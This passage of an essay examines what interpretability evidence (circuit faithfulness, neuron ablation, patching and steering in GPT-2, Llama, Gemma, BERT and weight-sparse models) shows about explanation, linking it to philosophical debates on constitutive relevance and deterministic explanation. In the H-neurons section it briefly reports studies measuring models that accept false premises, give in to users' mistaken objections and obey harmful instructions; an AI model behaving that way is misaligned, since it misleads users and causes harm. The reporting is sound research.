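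This complicates the completeness score, because Wang and colleagues knock out parts of the circuit and let the rest of the model respond. A circuit is therefore penalised for omitting backups even if they do nothing in an ordinary run. Explaining why the model is robust requires knowing about the backups, but explaining why it answered "Mary" on a particular occasion may not. The gap of 3.09 shows that the circuit and the model respond differently to the same knockouts, but it alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from components that were already contributing before the knockouts.

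Ordinary ablation is also poor at finding backups, which matter only when something else has failed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares how well different methods rank the IOI backups above GPT-2 small's other heads. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the reference values. Co-ablation, which looks for heads that matter once others are gone, scored between 0.941 and 0.974. It did better whether the reference values were zeros, averages, activations from other inputs or random noise.

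### Necessary edges and sufficient circuits

A circuit can contain components that are necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient for it, and that explain little about how the network produces it. A fuse has this role in a lamp. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, found an especially clear difference between the connections a model needs for a behaviour and those that are enough to reproduce it.

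Punzo and colleagues asked how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a word such as "doctor", while "The victim was blinded by the" could continue with "light". They averaged the logits of roughly 400 to 450 nouns for people and subtracted the average for a similar number of nouns for things. A model passed a pair of sentences if this difference was positive for the first and negative for the second.

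Punzo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Each model passed between 45% and 50% of the 9,532 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For each model, they used only the pairs it passed, so the circuits don't explain its failures.

For each pair, they ran the model on the second sentence, inserted the circuit's activations from the first, and measured how far the result moved towards the first sentence's score:

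faithfulness = (patched − second) / (first − second)

If the scores are 2 for the first sentence and −2 for the second, and patching raises the second to 1.4, the faithfulness is 3.4 / 4, or 85%. Punzo and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit in each model that reached 85% faithfulness on average. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

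Punzo and colleagues then cut connections from the otherwise intact models, starting with those they had ranked highest. Cutting only the top 20 reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models, while cutting other sets of 20 did much less damage. When they removed these core connections and searched again for a circuit, they found no strong backup.

A handful of connections were necessary as a group, but recovering most of the behaviour required far more. One likely reason is that some of the core connections are bottlenecks. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important, even though that MLP had little direct effect on the preference for people or things. Most of the direct effect came from later MLPs, and cutting an early connection deprives all of them of information about the verb.

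The evidence that the circuits are sufficient also needs qualifying, because Punzo and colleagues took the inserted activations from a complete run on the first sentence, and components outside the circuit may have helped compute them. Miller and colleagues note that in tests in this direction, information from that sentence can reach the output by routes outside the circuit. Running the first sentence and replacing everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of what the circuit can do alone.

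The circuits also had a limited domain. When Punzo and colleagues tested them on different sentences with names as the possible completions, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 5% to 52%, while the full models scored between 84% and 94%.

Connections can also be necessary together without being necessary individually. After the further training in *Circuit Condensation*, cutting all the connections in a model's IOI circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0.52, while cutting equally many random ones left it at 0.98 (medians over eight models and three training runs). Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut one at a time. Without the further training, the figure was 0%.

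"Sufficient" can mean something weaker than it does in these studies. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet". They left the rest of the model intact and did two things to the components that interested them:

- To measure necessity, they replaced the components' activations with averages and calculated how much of the preference for the right verb disappeared.
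- To measure sufficiency, they inserted the activations from "The keys to the cabinet" and calculated how far the preference moved towards its value for that phrase.

They looked for the smallest set of neurons that scored at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the model's preference is +3 for "key" and −3 for "keys", where a positive number favours "is". Averaging a set that is 50% necessary reduces the preference from 3 to 1.5, so the model still favours "is". Swapping a set that is 50% sufficient moves the preference to 0, so the model favours neither verb. These results show that the components have a large influence on the choice, which is a claim about difference-making, but not that they could produce the right verb without the other components.

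### Does the circuit cause the behaviour or constitute it?

A circuit may cause a model's behaviour, or it may be part of what that behaviour consists in. For comparison, when one member of a choir sings louder, she may cause a window to rattle. She also makes the choir louder, but not by causing a separate event, because her singing is part of the choir's sound.

Whether a circuit can cause a behaviour depends on what we count as the behaviour. A circuit can cause a difference between logits, because the logits are separate quantities that the network computes after the circuit's activations. But if the behaviour is the whole process of completing a sentence, from tokens to logits, then the circuit's activity is part of that behaviour.

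Philosophers of science call the second relation constitutive relevance. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) say that something is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it is part of the mechanism responsible for that phenomenon. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) applies this picture to neural networks, with the behaviour of the whole system at the higher level and its organised parts at the lower level.

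In 2007, Carl Craver proposed mutual manipulability as a test for constitutive relevance. As *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises it, a component must be part of the whole, an ideal intervention on the component must change what the whole does, and an ideal intervention on what the whole does must change the component.

The name movers appear to pass the test. They are part of GPT-2 small, and changing their activations can change how the model completes a sentence. Their activations also change when we make the model do something else by giving it a sentence with three different names. A head with the same activation on every input would fail, even if the model couldn't work without it, because changing the task wouldn't change its activation.

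Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that the test requires something impossible. An ideal intervention on the whole may affect the component only through the whole. But changing the whole already involves changing some of its parts, just as nobody can make a choir louder without changing any of its singers. The same problem arises when we give the model a different sentence. The new input affects the heads directly, and the change in the heads is part of the change in how the model completes the sentence. Critics concluded that Craver had confused constitution with causation.

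Some of the same critics respond by accepting that we can't separate the whole from its parts and treating this as evidence. If every attempt to change the whole also changes some of its parts, the best explanation may be that the parts constitute the whole. Şerban and Holm describe this as the "No De-Coupling" account in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. But a failure to separate the whole from its parts might also mean that nobody has found the right intervention.

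Craver and colleagues replaced the original test with "matched interlevel experiments". We change the conditions that start the process and see whether the component responds, then change the component and see whether the end of the process responds. We don't need to intervene on the whole itself. On this view, a relevant component lies causally between the start and the end. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already proposed a similar idea and accepted that many relations between mechanisms and their parts would turn out to be causal.

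In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) deny that the new account preserves the spirit of the old one without its confusions. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* grants that the new account avoids the incoherence, but argues that it does so by reducing constitution to causal mediation, in which one thing influences another through an intermediate step.

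That is a serious problem for anyone who wanted constitution to be a distinct, non-causal relation. It matters much less for circuits, because researchers already know the order in which a network computes its activations and want to know which components transmit the relevant information from the input to the logits. Calling such a component a constituent of the behaviour as well seems to add little.

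However, the two experiments have to concern the same information. In Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, the activation of the connection that contributes only positions changes with the input, because it also contains information about the characters, which the model doesn't use there. Patching in the activation from another input doesn't change the output, which shows that the connection doesn't transmit information about the characters. A researcher who only set the activation to zero might conclude that it does, because that disrupts the output.

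### What good scores support

Good scores support a claim of causal determination in the difference-making sense. For the IOI circuit, the claim would be that, on sentences from these 15 templates, most of the right name's average lead is due to the 26 heads having their ordinary activations rather than their average activations on sentences with three different names. Good completeness scores would also support the claim that the model depends on these heads as the circuit does, and good minimality scores would support the claim that every head contributes. The IOI evidence supports the claim about the average lead and a weak version of minimality, but the results of the search for damaging subsets count against completeness.

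The faithfulness score also supports a limited claim of modal determination. A network is deterministic, so if the circuit gives "Mary" the higher logit on a sentence when everything else has its reference value, it will always do so under those conditions. To claim that the circuit fixes the answer more generally, a researcher has to vary the activations outside it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) considers a demanding version of this test, in which any component outside the circuit may take any value it had on the training data. In early results, this test was much harder to pass than one that replaces those components with averages.

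Nomological determination would require the weights to ensure the same result on untested inputs. The animacy circuits failed on new sentences, which shows that inferring this from tested inputs is risky. Logical determination would require a derivation, which experiments don't provide.

Evidence for one claim about causal determination may not support another. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) tests fixed sets of heads by removing them and by patching in two directions. It holds that a statistically significant effect establishes neither that a set is minimal nor that it is the only one.

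## Do small sets of neurons explain what a model does?

Wang and colleagues built their circuit from attention heads and left every MLP in the model running. Other researchers work with the single neurons inside the MLPs, and claim that a few of them, out of hundreds of thousands, account for a behaviour. Four different findings can lie behind such a claim:

- The neurons predict the behaviour, so their activations tell a researcher what the model will do.
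- Changing the neurons changes the behaviour.
- The neurons suffice for the behaviour when the other components have reference values.
- The neurons fix the behaviour, so it can't fail to occur across a stated range of possibilities.

### Neurons that suffice for a behaviour

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", the correct verb is "are" rather than "is". After "The athlete that the managers like", it is "does" rather than "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. They measured the gap between the model's logits for the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find neurons and another 40 to test them.

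The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect instead of intervening on it. They took the difference between the neuron's activations on two matching phrases, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and multiplied it by the rate at which the logit gap changes with the activation. If the activation is 2 higher for the plural, and each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the gap, the neuron scores 0.2. To get the rates quickly, they replaced the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations, but they tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

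When Arora and colleagues set the other MLP neurons to average activations, the 200 or so highest-scoring neurons reproduced nearly the whole logit gap. When they set those 200 to average activations instead, the gap almost disappeared. They count a neuron separately at each position in the text, so the number of different neurons may be lower. They describe a circuit of about 100 neurons as enough to control the behaviour.

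This is good evidence of sufficiency, but only among MLP neurons. The test leaves the attention heads running, and only they can bring the information that "athlete" is singular to the position where the model predicts the verb.

A list of neurons also leaves out the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, the circuit still needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

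A team at OpenAI got much smaller circuits by changing how it trained the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team trained models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

The team then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they used a training procedure to search for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. To test whether the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, the team ablated them and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance.

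One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes information. One neuron has a positive activation on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal favours the matching mark. Because it includes attention, this circuit covers the route from the opening mark to the answer, unlike the agreement neurons.

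Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a high average indicates that one list is nested inside another. The team realised that a longer list should lower this average. For example, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. As predicted, the complete model closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Like the errors that Wang and colleagues predicted, this result doesn't depend on reference values.

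The sufficiency scores call for more caution because they measure a circuit plus an adjustment that the original model doesn't make. After removing everything outside the circuit, the team rescaled and shifted the final logits to improve the fit, and was unsure whether this was justified in general.

The circuits also come from sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. To connect the two, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned translations between their activations. It then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. These results, which the team calls preliminary, show that the signal influences the ordinary model, but not that the ordinary model contains the same 12-node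 circuit.

Even in a sparse model, a component may also have a role outside the circuit being studied. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models have an interpretable role, but also that the same weight can contribute differently to many circuits. A correct account of what a neuron does in one task may therefore leave out other things it does.

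### Neurons that steer an answer

Arora and colleagues also examined the two-step question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they traced 257 neurons with high scores on this question. They then chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which language models had written, and sorted them into six groups. For example, the "Texas" group has two neurons and the "say a capital" group has four.

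They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's supposed role. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering the sixth group, "state", did not change the top answer.

Arora and colleagues also multiplied the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2 in 50 questions of this type. In most of them, they could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

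These results show that the neurons affect the answer, but not that the 23 neurons could produce it without the other 234 high-scoring neurons or the rest of the model. The choice of multiplier also matters, because an activation at −4 times its usual value may never occur in an ordinary run. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

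Similar claims go back several years. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The version they used has 36,864 MLP neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its usual value and added up the estimated effects on the probability of "Dublin". They kept the neurons that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact.

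Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues did the same to neurons chosen only for being very active, the average change was less than 2% in either case.

A 29% fall in an answer's probability need not change the model's top prediction. If "Dublin" starts at 60%, it falls to about 43%, which could still be higher than any other answer. Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the weights through which the neurons affect the rest of the model. The false answer they chose became the model's top prediction 34.4% of the time, compared with 0% when they edited random neurons.

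Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made the model less likely to use a range of plural words. It also made the model less likely to use "scattered", which is more common with plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns in how words occur together, not knowledge.

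Editing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues write that "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model." This is strong evidence against the claim that the neurons determine the choice, but weaker evidence against the claim that they contribute to it, because a neuron can shift a score without changing which answer scores highest, as h1 did in the toy network.

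Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method that edits MLP weights to replace a fact. ROME produced the chosen answer at least 96% of the time in their main tests, but the change often didn't carry over to other wordings of the same fact. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Rome" as the capital of Canada but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The edits reliably controlled the answer to one phrase without changing a general store of facts that the model's other answers depended on.

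### Neurons that predict an error

Language models sometimes give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families.

The researchers asked each model trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. They measured each neuron's share of its MLP's output on the tokens that stated the answer. They then trained a classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights in the classifier to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons". These made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, depending on the model, and numbered about 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

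On new trivia answers, classifiers that used H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers also did better on other question sets, except that the one for Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.1% on questions about things that don't exist, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

The evidence so far is only predictive, and prediction doesn't establish control, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) also warns. To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading text, gave in to a user's mistaken objection or obeyed harmful instructions. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller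 models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these figures are percentage points per unit of the factor, the rates rose by only about seven to nine points over the range.

Gao and colleagues selected neurons that predicted false answers to trivia questions, but their interventions tested and changed a related behaviour, excessive compliance. They connect the two by proposing that a model hallucinates because it tries to satisfy a request for an answer. This is plausible, especially for questions with false premises, but it is a further hypothesis about why the neurons predict wrong trivia answers. They also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

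Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with a stricter way of labelling answers. The neurons they found were again predictive, but intervening on them had small effects. Suppressing the nine neurons found for trivia questions in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma 4B, a related medical model, suppressing seven neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points.

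The direction of this effect is surprising, because suppressing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so a model that became more cautious would also score lower. Another is that they kept neurons with negative classifier weights, which Gao and colleagues had excluded. In either case, the result gives little support to the idea that these neurons cause the hallucinations they predict.

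The choice of neurons was also not unique. Across three question sets, 19 of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues examined had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with some neuron outside the selected set. If two neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier trained to use few neurons may keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. When Cavus and colleagues used a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

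### Comparing the evidence

The table separates the four findings for each set of neurons.

| Neurons or circuit | Predict the behaviour | Change it | Suffice for it | Fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 neurons for verb agreement | Not tested separately | Yes, averaging them nearly removes the preference | Yes, with attention running | Not shown |
| 23 neurons for the capital of Texas | Not tested separately | Yes, for five of six groups | Not shown | Not shown |
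| Circuits in weight-sparse models | Yes, in the bracket task, where the signal's strength tracks the errors | Yes | Yes, after adjusting the logits | Not shown |
| H-neurons | Yes, usually | Yes for compliance, but only slightly for accuracy | Not shown | Not shown |
| About four neurons per fact in BERT | Partly, since they are more active on text that expresses the fact | Yes, but often without changing the answer | Not shown | Not shown |

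None of these studies shows that the neurons determine the behaviour, because a circuit that reproduces it with one set of average activations might fail with another. *WASD* (2026) comes closer to that claim, because it looks for minimal sets of neurons that are causally sufficient for a behaviour and holds their activations fixed to control the model, for instance to make it generate text in another language.

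### A switch and the machine it controls

A calculator might have a switch that selects addition or multiplication. If we enter 3 and 4, the switch determines whether the display shows 7 or 12. We can predict the result from the switch's position and change the result by moving the switch. But to learn how the calculator multiplies, we have to examine the circuits that do the multiplication.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study of steering with single neurons, argues that "a single neuron does not compute the behavior it controls." On its account, the neuron adds a small disturbance, and later components do most of the computation, amplifying the disturbance until the model settles on a different behaviour. Below a certain strength, the disturbance has no visible effect on behaviour. The controlling neurons look no different from others in the same layer.

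The computation we want to explain can also happen before the unit we pick out. Suppose we treat the score z in the toy network as a unit. A positive z fixes the answer as "yes" over all sixteen settings of the hidden units, and setting z to −5 always changes the answer to "no". So z predicts, controls and fixes the answer. But z is only the sum of the hidden units' contributions, so we can't learn from it which units contributed or why they were on.

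A sufficiency test can reveal this gap. If we run z alone, holding the four hidden units at their averages, z has the same value on every input, so the network always gives the same answer. A circuit passes this kind of test only if it can still compute the right activations from the inputs that remain. This is why the evidence for the quotation-mark circuit is stronger than a demonstration that one of its neurons can change the mark. But in the agreement test, the attention heads may have done some of this computation.

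Like the patches that Makelov and colleagues studied, steering can also mislead by working through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Barez and colleagues add that one intervention may affect several features at once, so they don't treat successful steering as a mechanistic explanation by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* likewise distinguishes finding a way to control a trait such as politeness from showing that the model has an internal variable for it. To support the second claim, a researcher could show that the effect transfers to new kinds of input, that it is confined to a specific part of the model's activations, and that the intervention combines predictably with the rest of the computation.

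### Why control is still evidence

Control is still relevant to explanation, because a neuron that gives selective, graded and predictable control is much more likely to have the same influence in an ordinary run.

Selective control changes one behaviour and leaves others mostly unchanged. When Dai and colleagues disabled 20 neurons associated with places of birth, BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the right words, rose by 107% on facts about places of birth and by 1.1% on other facts. General damage to the model would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

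Under graded control, the behaviour changes gradually as the activation changes. An effect that begins with small changes around the usual activation is more likely to reflect how the model normally works than one that appears only at an extreme value, where the intervention may have pushed the model into a state it never normally reaches. The H-neurons are an imperfect example, because in some tests compliance fell as the activation rose. Gao and colleagues think strong amplification may have pushed the models into unfamiliar states.

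Predictable control is the most informative of the three. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, rather than produce nonsense or stop naming capitals. We would expect this if the neurons told a separate process which state's capital to find. The mistakes with long lists are even better evidence, because the team derived them from the circuit and then found them in the complete model without changing any activations.

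Neurons that pass such tests can explain some aspects of a behaviour even if most of the computation happens elsewhere. In the calculator, the switch explains why the display shows 12 rather than 7. Similarly, the "Texas" neurons may explain why the model outputs "Austin" rather than the capital of another state. They don't explain how the model got from Dallas to Texas, since their activations are the result of that step.

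## Must the explanation guarantee what it explains?

None of the neuron studies showed that a few neurons determine a behaviour, and the indirect-object circuit recovers only 87% of the right name's lead over the wrong one. If an explanation must guarantee what it explains, these results are at best parts of explanations. Philosophers have argued about this requirement since the 1950s, mostly using examples from medicine, coin tossing and radioactive decay.

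### Seeing why it had to happen

Gijsbers defends the requirement. He holds that we understand why something is the case only when we see why it had to be, given something else. For example, a vase broke because it fell, and it wouldn't have broken otherwise. But if we know only that Mr Jones went to bed at nine on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, we can predict that he will do the same on Thursday but not explain it. We could explain it by adding that Jones never breaks a routine unless something unexpected happens, and that nothing unexpected happened on Thursday.

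His determination theory turns this idea into a definition. A request for an explanation has the form "Why E rather than any other member of this set?", where no two members of the set can be true together. An explanation is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

1. It contains at least one statement of the form "F rather than any of these alternatives".
2. It contains the statement that some member of the set in the question is true.
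3. It entails E.
4. It entails that, for each alternative to F, some intervention that brings about the alternative would leave E less than certain.
5. All its statements are true.

In this theory, both the question and the answer contain a contrast. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean "rather than throw it away" or "rather than another fruit", and Adam's hunger answers only the first. Gijsbers argues that the contrast in the answer must also fit the question. For example, saying that Adam rather than someone else was hungry doesn't explain why he ate the apple rather than leaving it alone.

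This double contrast also solves the hexed salt problem. "It dissolved because it was hexed" is a poor explanation when it suggests a contrast with ordinary salt, which dissolves too. But suppose a sorcerer's apprentice means to put silicon dioxide in water, takes the wrong jar and is surprised when the lump dissolves. "Because it is hexed salt" is a good answer here, since silicon dioxide would not have dissolved. Similarly, a circuit account that mentions an idle neuron is wrong only if it implies that the neuron's activation made a difference.

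The second condition makes the guarantee less demanding than it may seem. Suppose that when Adam is hungry, he either eats the apple or saves it for later, and when he isn't, he feeds it to the snake. His hunger can't explain why he ate the apple rather than saving it. It can explain why he ate it rather than feeding it to the snake, because if we assume he did one of those two things, his hunger guarantees that he ate it. Similarly, a circuit can explain why a model preferred "Mary" to "John" without guaranteeing that "Mary" beats every other token.

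Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, suggests why we might want an explanation to guarantee what it explains. He argues that we ask for an explanation only when, for all else we know, things might have turned out differently. This rarely happens in mathematics, where we usually know a result because we have proved it, and the proof shows that it couldn't be otherwise. In history and science, we often know that something happened without knowing that it had to. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union did not seem inevitable allies, so we ask why they made a pact. In a causal explanation, we deduce the event from earlier events and deterministic laws, which shows that, given those, it had to happen.

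Mellor thinks an explanation should ideally guarantee what it explains, but does not have to. If the event had no sufficient cause, or nobody can discover one, an account can still make the event more probable. He would start to call such an account an explanation, in the most basic sense, once the probability exceeds one half.

### Causes that leave the outcome open

The philosopher Michael Scriven gave a well-known counterexample in 1959. Untreated syphilis can lead to paresis, a severe disease of the brain, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. If a patient does develop paresis, the syphilis seems to explain why, although it did not guarantee the disease or even make it likely.

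Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon went further and denied that an event's probability affects how well we can explain it. Suppose two brown-eyed parents each carry one gene for blue eyes. On a simple model of inheritance, their child has a 75% chance of brown eyes and a 25% chance of blue. Salmon thought we understand either outcome equally well, because the same process leads to both. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), he warned against casual analogies between deductive and statistical explanations. Hempel originally required a statistical explanation to make the event almost certain, but Gijsbers reports that such examples led Hempel to drop this requirement in 1977.

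Anscombe argues in *Causality and determination* that an effect derives from its cause, and that necessity is not part of what "cause" means. For example, a girl may catch a cold from her brother even if the same contact could have left her healthy. Steward (2022) endorses this conclusion in *What does causality have to do with necessity?*. If it is right, explanatory realism does not require a guarantee, because a cause can determine its effect, in Kim's broad sense, without necessitating it.

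Lewis's weak version of realism doesn't require a guarantee either. Taylor quotes him as saying it is very unlikely that anyone could know or convey all the information that would help to explain an event, so on Lewis's view practically every explanation people give is partial.

Philosophers also dispute the common view that grounds necessitate what they ground. According to Richardson (2019), part of the view's appeal is the idea that a full explanation necessitates what it explains. Trogdon argues for the view in *Grounding*. In *Against Grounding Necessitarianism*, Skiles (2014) argues that a fact can hold wholly in virtue of other facts even though those facts could have held without it.

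*Grounding, Necessity, and Relevance* (2023) illustrates the dispute with the death of Socrates, which made his wife Xanthippe a widow. His death alone didn't guarantee this, since he could have died without marrying her. Skiles's side can say the death is still the full ground and the marriage is only a background condition. The other side replies that the full ground is the death together with the marriage.

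The same question arises about a model's accuracy. Suppose the model answers 95 of a test's 100 sentences correctly. If the test had contained another hundred sentences, those results would have been the same, but the accuracy might have been different. We can say either that the hundred results fully ground the accuracy, or that they do so only together with the fact that the test contained no other sentences. Richardson (2021), in *Grounding is necessary and contingent*, proposes that each answer is right about a different kind of grounding. On this view, grounds necessitate what they ground when they explain what it is for something to be the case, but need not when they explain why it is the case.

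### An unknown factor that completes the guarantee

Gijsbers replies to Scriven that the explanation of Jones's paresis contains a hidden guarantee. If paresis has deterministic causes, then there is some further property H, and anyone with both untreated syphilis and H develops paresis. We don't know what H is, but our reasons for thinking the process is deterministic are also reasons to believe that H exists, and since Jones fell ill, he must have had it.

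Gijsbers calls this the non-specific deductive model. If a is Jones, F is having untreated syphilis and G is having paresis, the explanation has this form:

- F(a)
- There is some H such that H(a), and F(a) together with H(a) ensures G(a).
- Therefore, G(a)

On this model, the proportion of syphilis patients who develop paresis doesn't affect how well we can explain Jones's case. Suppose H is smoking. If Jones smoked, the number of other patients who smoke makes no difference to the explanation of his illness. The proportion can still matter as evidence if there are rival causes. If smoking alone caused paresis in 40% of cases and syphilis alone in 1%, we would have reason to doubt that syphilis was the cause when a smoker with syphilis developed paresis.

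The model also allows Gijsbers to agree with Salmon about the blue-eyed child while respecting an objection from Mellor. Salmon and Jeffrey give the same explanation whichever outcome occurs. Mellor objects that nothing can explain an event if it would equally have explained the event not happening. In Gijsbers's version, the explanations of the two outcomes are equally good but differ in one premise. Let H be whatever makes a parent pass on the gene for blue eyes. The child has blue eyes if H is true of both parents, and brown eyes otherwise.

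A further debate concerns causes that make an event less likely. In an example from Nancy Cartwright, a chemical strips the leaves from 80% of the poison oak plants sprayed with it. The spraying can explain why one plant lost its leaves, but another plant kept its leaves despite the spraying. Even so, we learn something about the second plant from knowing that it was sprayed. Gijsbers suggests that this makes the unknown factor that let it keep its leaves more specific, because a property that protects a sprayed plant is more specific than one that any healthy plant might have.

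The indirect-object circuit includes heads that lower the correct name's logit. These heads don't explain why "Mary" scored higher, but they show that the other components had to outweigh their effect.

### The rest of the network as H

The unknown factor, H, is easier to defend for a network than for a disease. In a deterministic network, H certainly exists, because the weights, the circuit's state and the state of everything outside the circuit together fix the logits. Researchers can also record H, whereas doctors can only infer that Jones had it.

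Suppose that contributions to the logits add up. In the bakery sentence, "Anna" leads "Tom" by 3. The circuit contributes 2.6 of this lead, or about 87%, and the rest of the network contributes 0.4. The circuit alone doesn't guarantee that "Anna" is ahead, because the rest of the network could favour "Tom" by 2.6 or more. H is the fact that it doesn't do so in this run. The circuit and H together guarantee that "Anna" is ahead.

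The explanation also needs the right contrast. If we ablate the circuit so that it contributes nothing, "Anna" still leads by 0.4, so we can't say the model preferred "Anna" because the circuit was active rather than ablated. Suppose we instead give the circuit its activations from the sentence in which Anna gives the bread away, and its contribution becomes −2.6. If the rest of the network stays the same, "Tom" leads by 2.2. The model therefore preferred "Anna" because the circuit was in the state that goes with Tom giving the bread rather than the state that goes with Anna giving it.

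We also have to limit what counts as the rest of the network. If H included the final logits, it would guarantee the answer by itself, and the circuit would add nothing to the explanation. H should therefore contain only what other components contribute, not the results of adding the circuit's contribution to theirs.

The model may seem to make explanation too easy, because we could say of any event in a deterministic world that something happened which made it inevitable. Gijsbers accepts that such a statement gives no understanding at all. He prefers to call it the worst possible explanation rather than no explanation, but thinks nothing depends on this choice.

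In *Causation*, Sosa and Tooley (1993) raise a related problem for the theory that a cause is anything sufficient for its effect under some actual condition. Suppose a circuit is in a state that ensures the answer given an actual condition H, and a researcher's mug happens to be blue. Then either the mug isn't blue or the circuit is in that state. From this either-or statement, H and the fact that the mug is blue, we can deduce the answer. The mug's colour would therefore count as a cause of the answer, and so would almost any other fact.

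Gijsbers's fourth condition excludes the mug, because painting it red wouldn't change the answer. Whether it excludes a neuron that contributes very little depends on the explanandum. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.01 to the lead, and would contribute −0.01 if we gave it its activation from the other sentence:

- If we are explaining why "Anna" is ahead, the neuron fails, because changing it lowers the lead only from 3 to 2.98.
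- If we are explaining why the lead is exactly 3, the neuron passes, and so does every other neuron whose contribution would change.
- If "Anna" leads by only 0.015 on some other sentence, changing the neuron reverses the answer, so it passes even as an explanation of which name is ahead.

Like Woodward's criterion, the condition is too easy to satisfy if we allow enormous activations as alternatives. We can prevent this by restricting the alternatives to activations the neuron has on relevant inputs.

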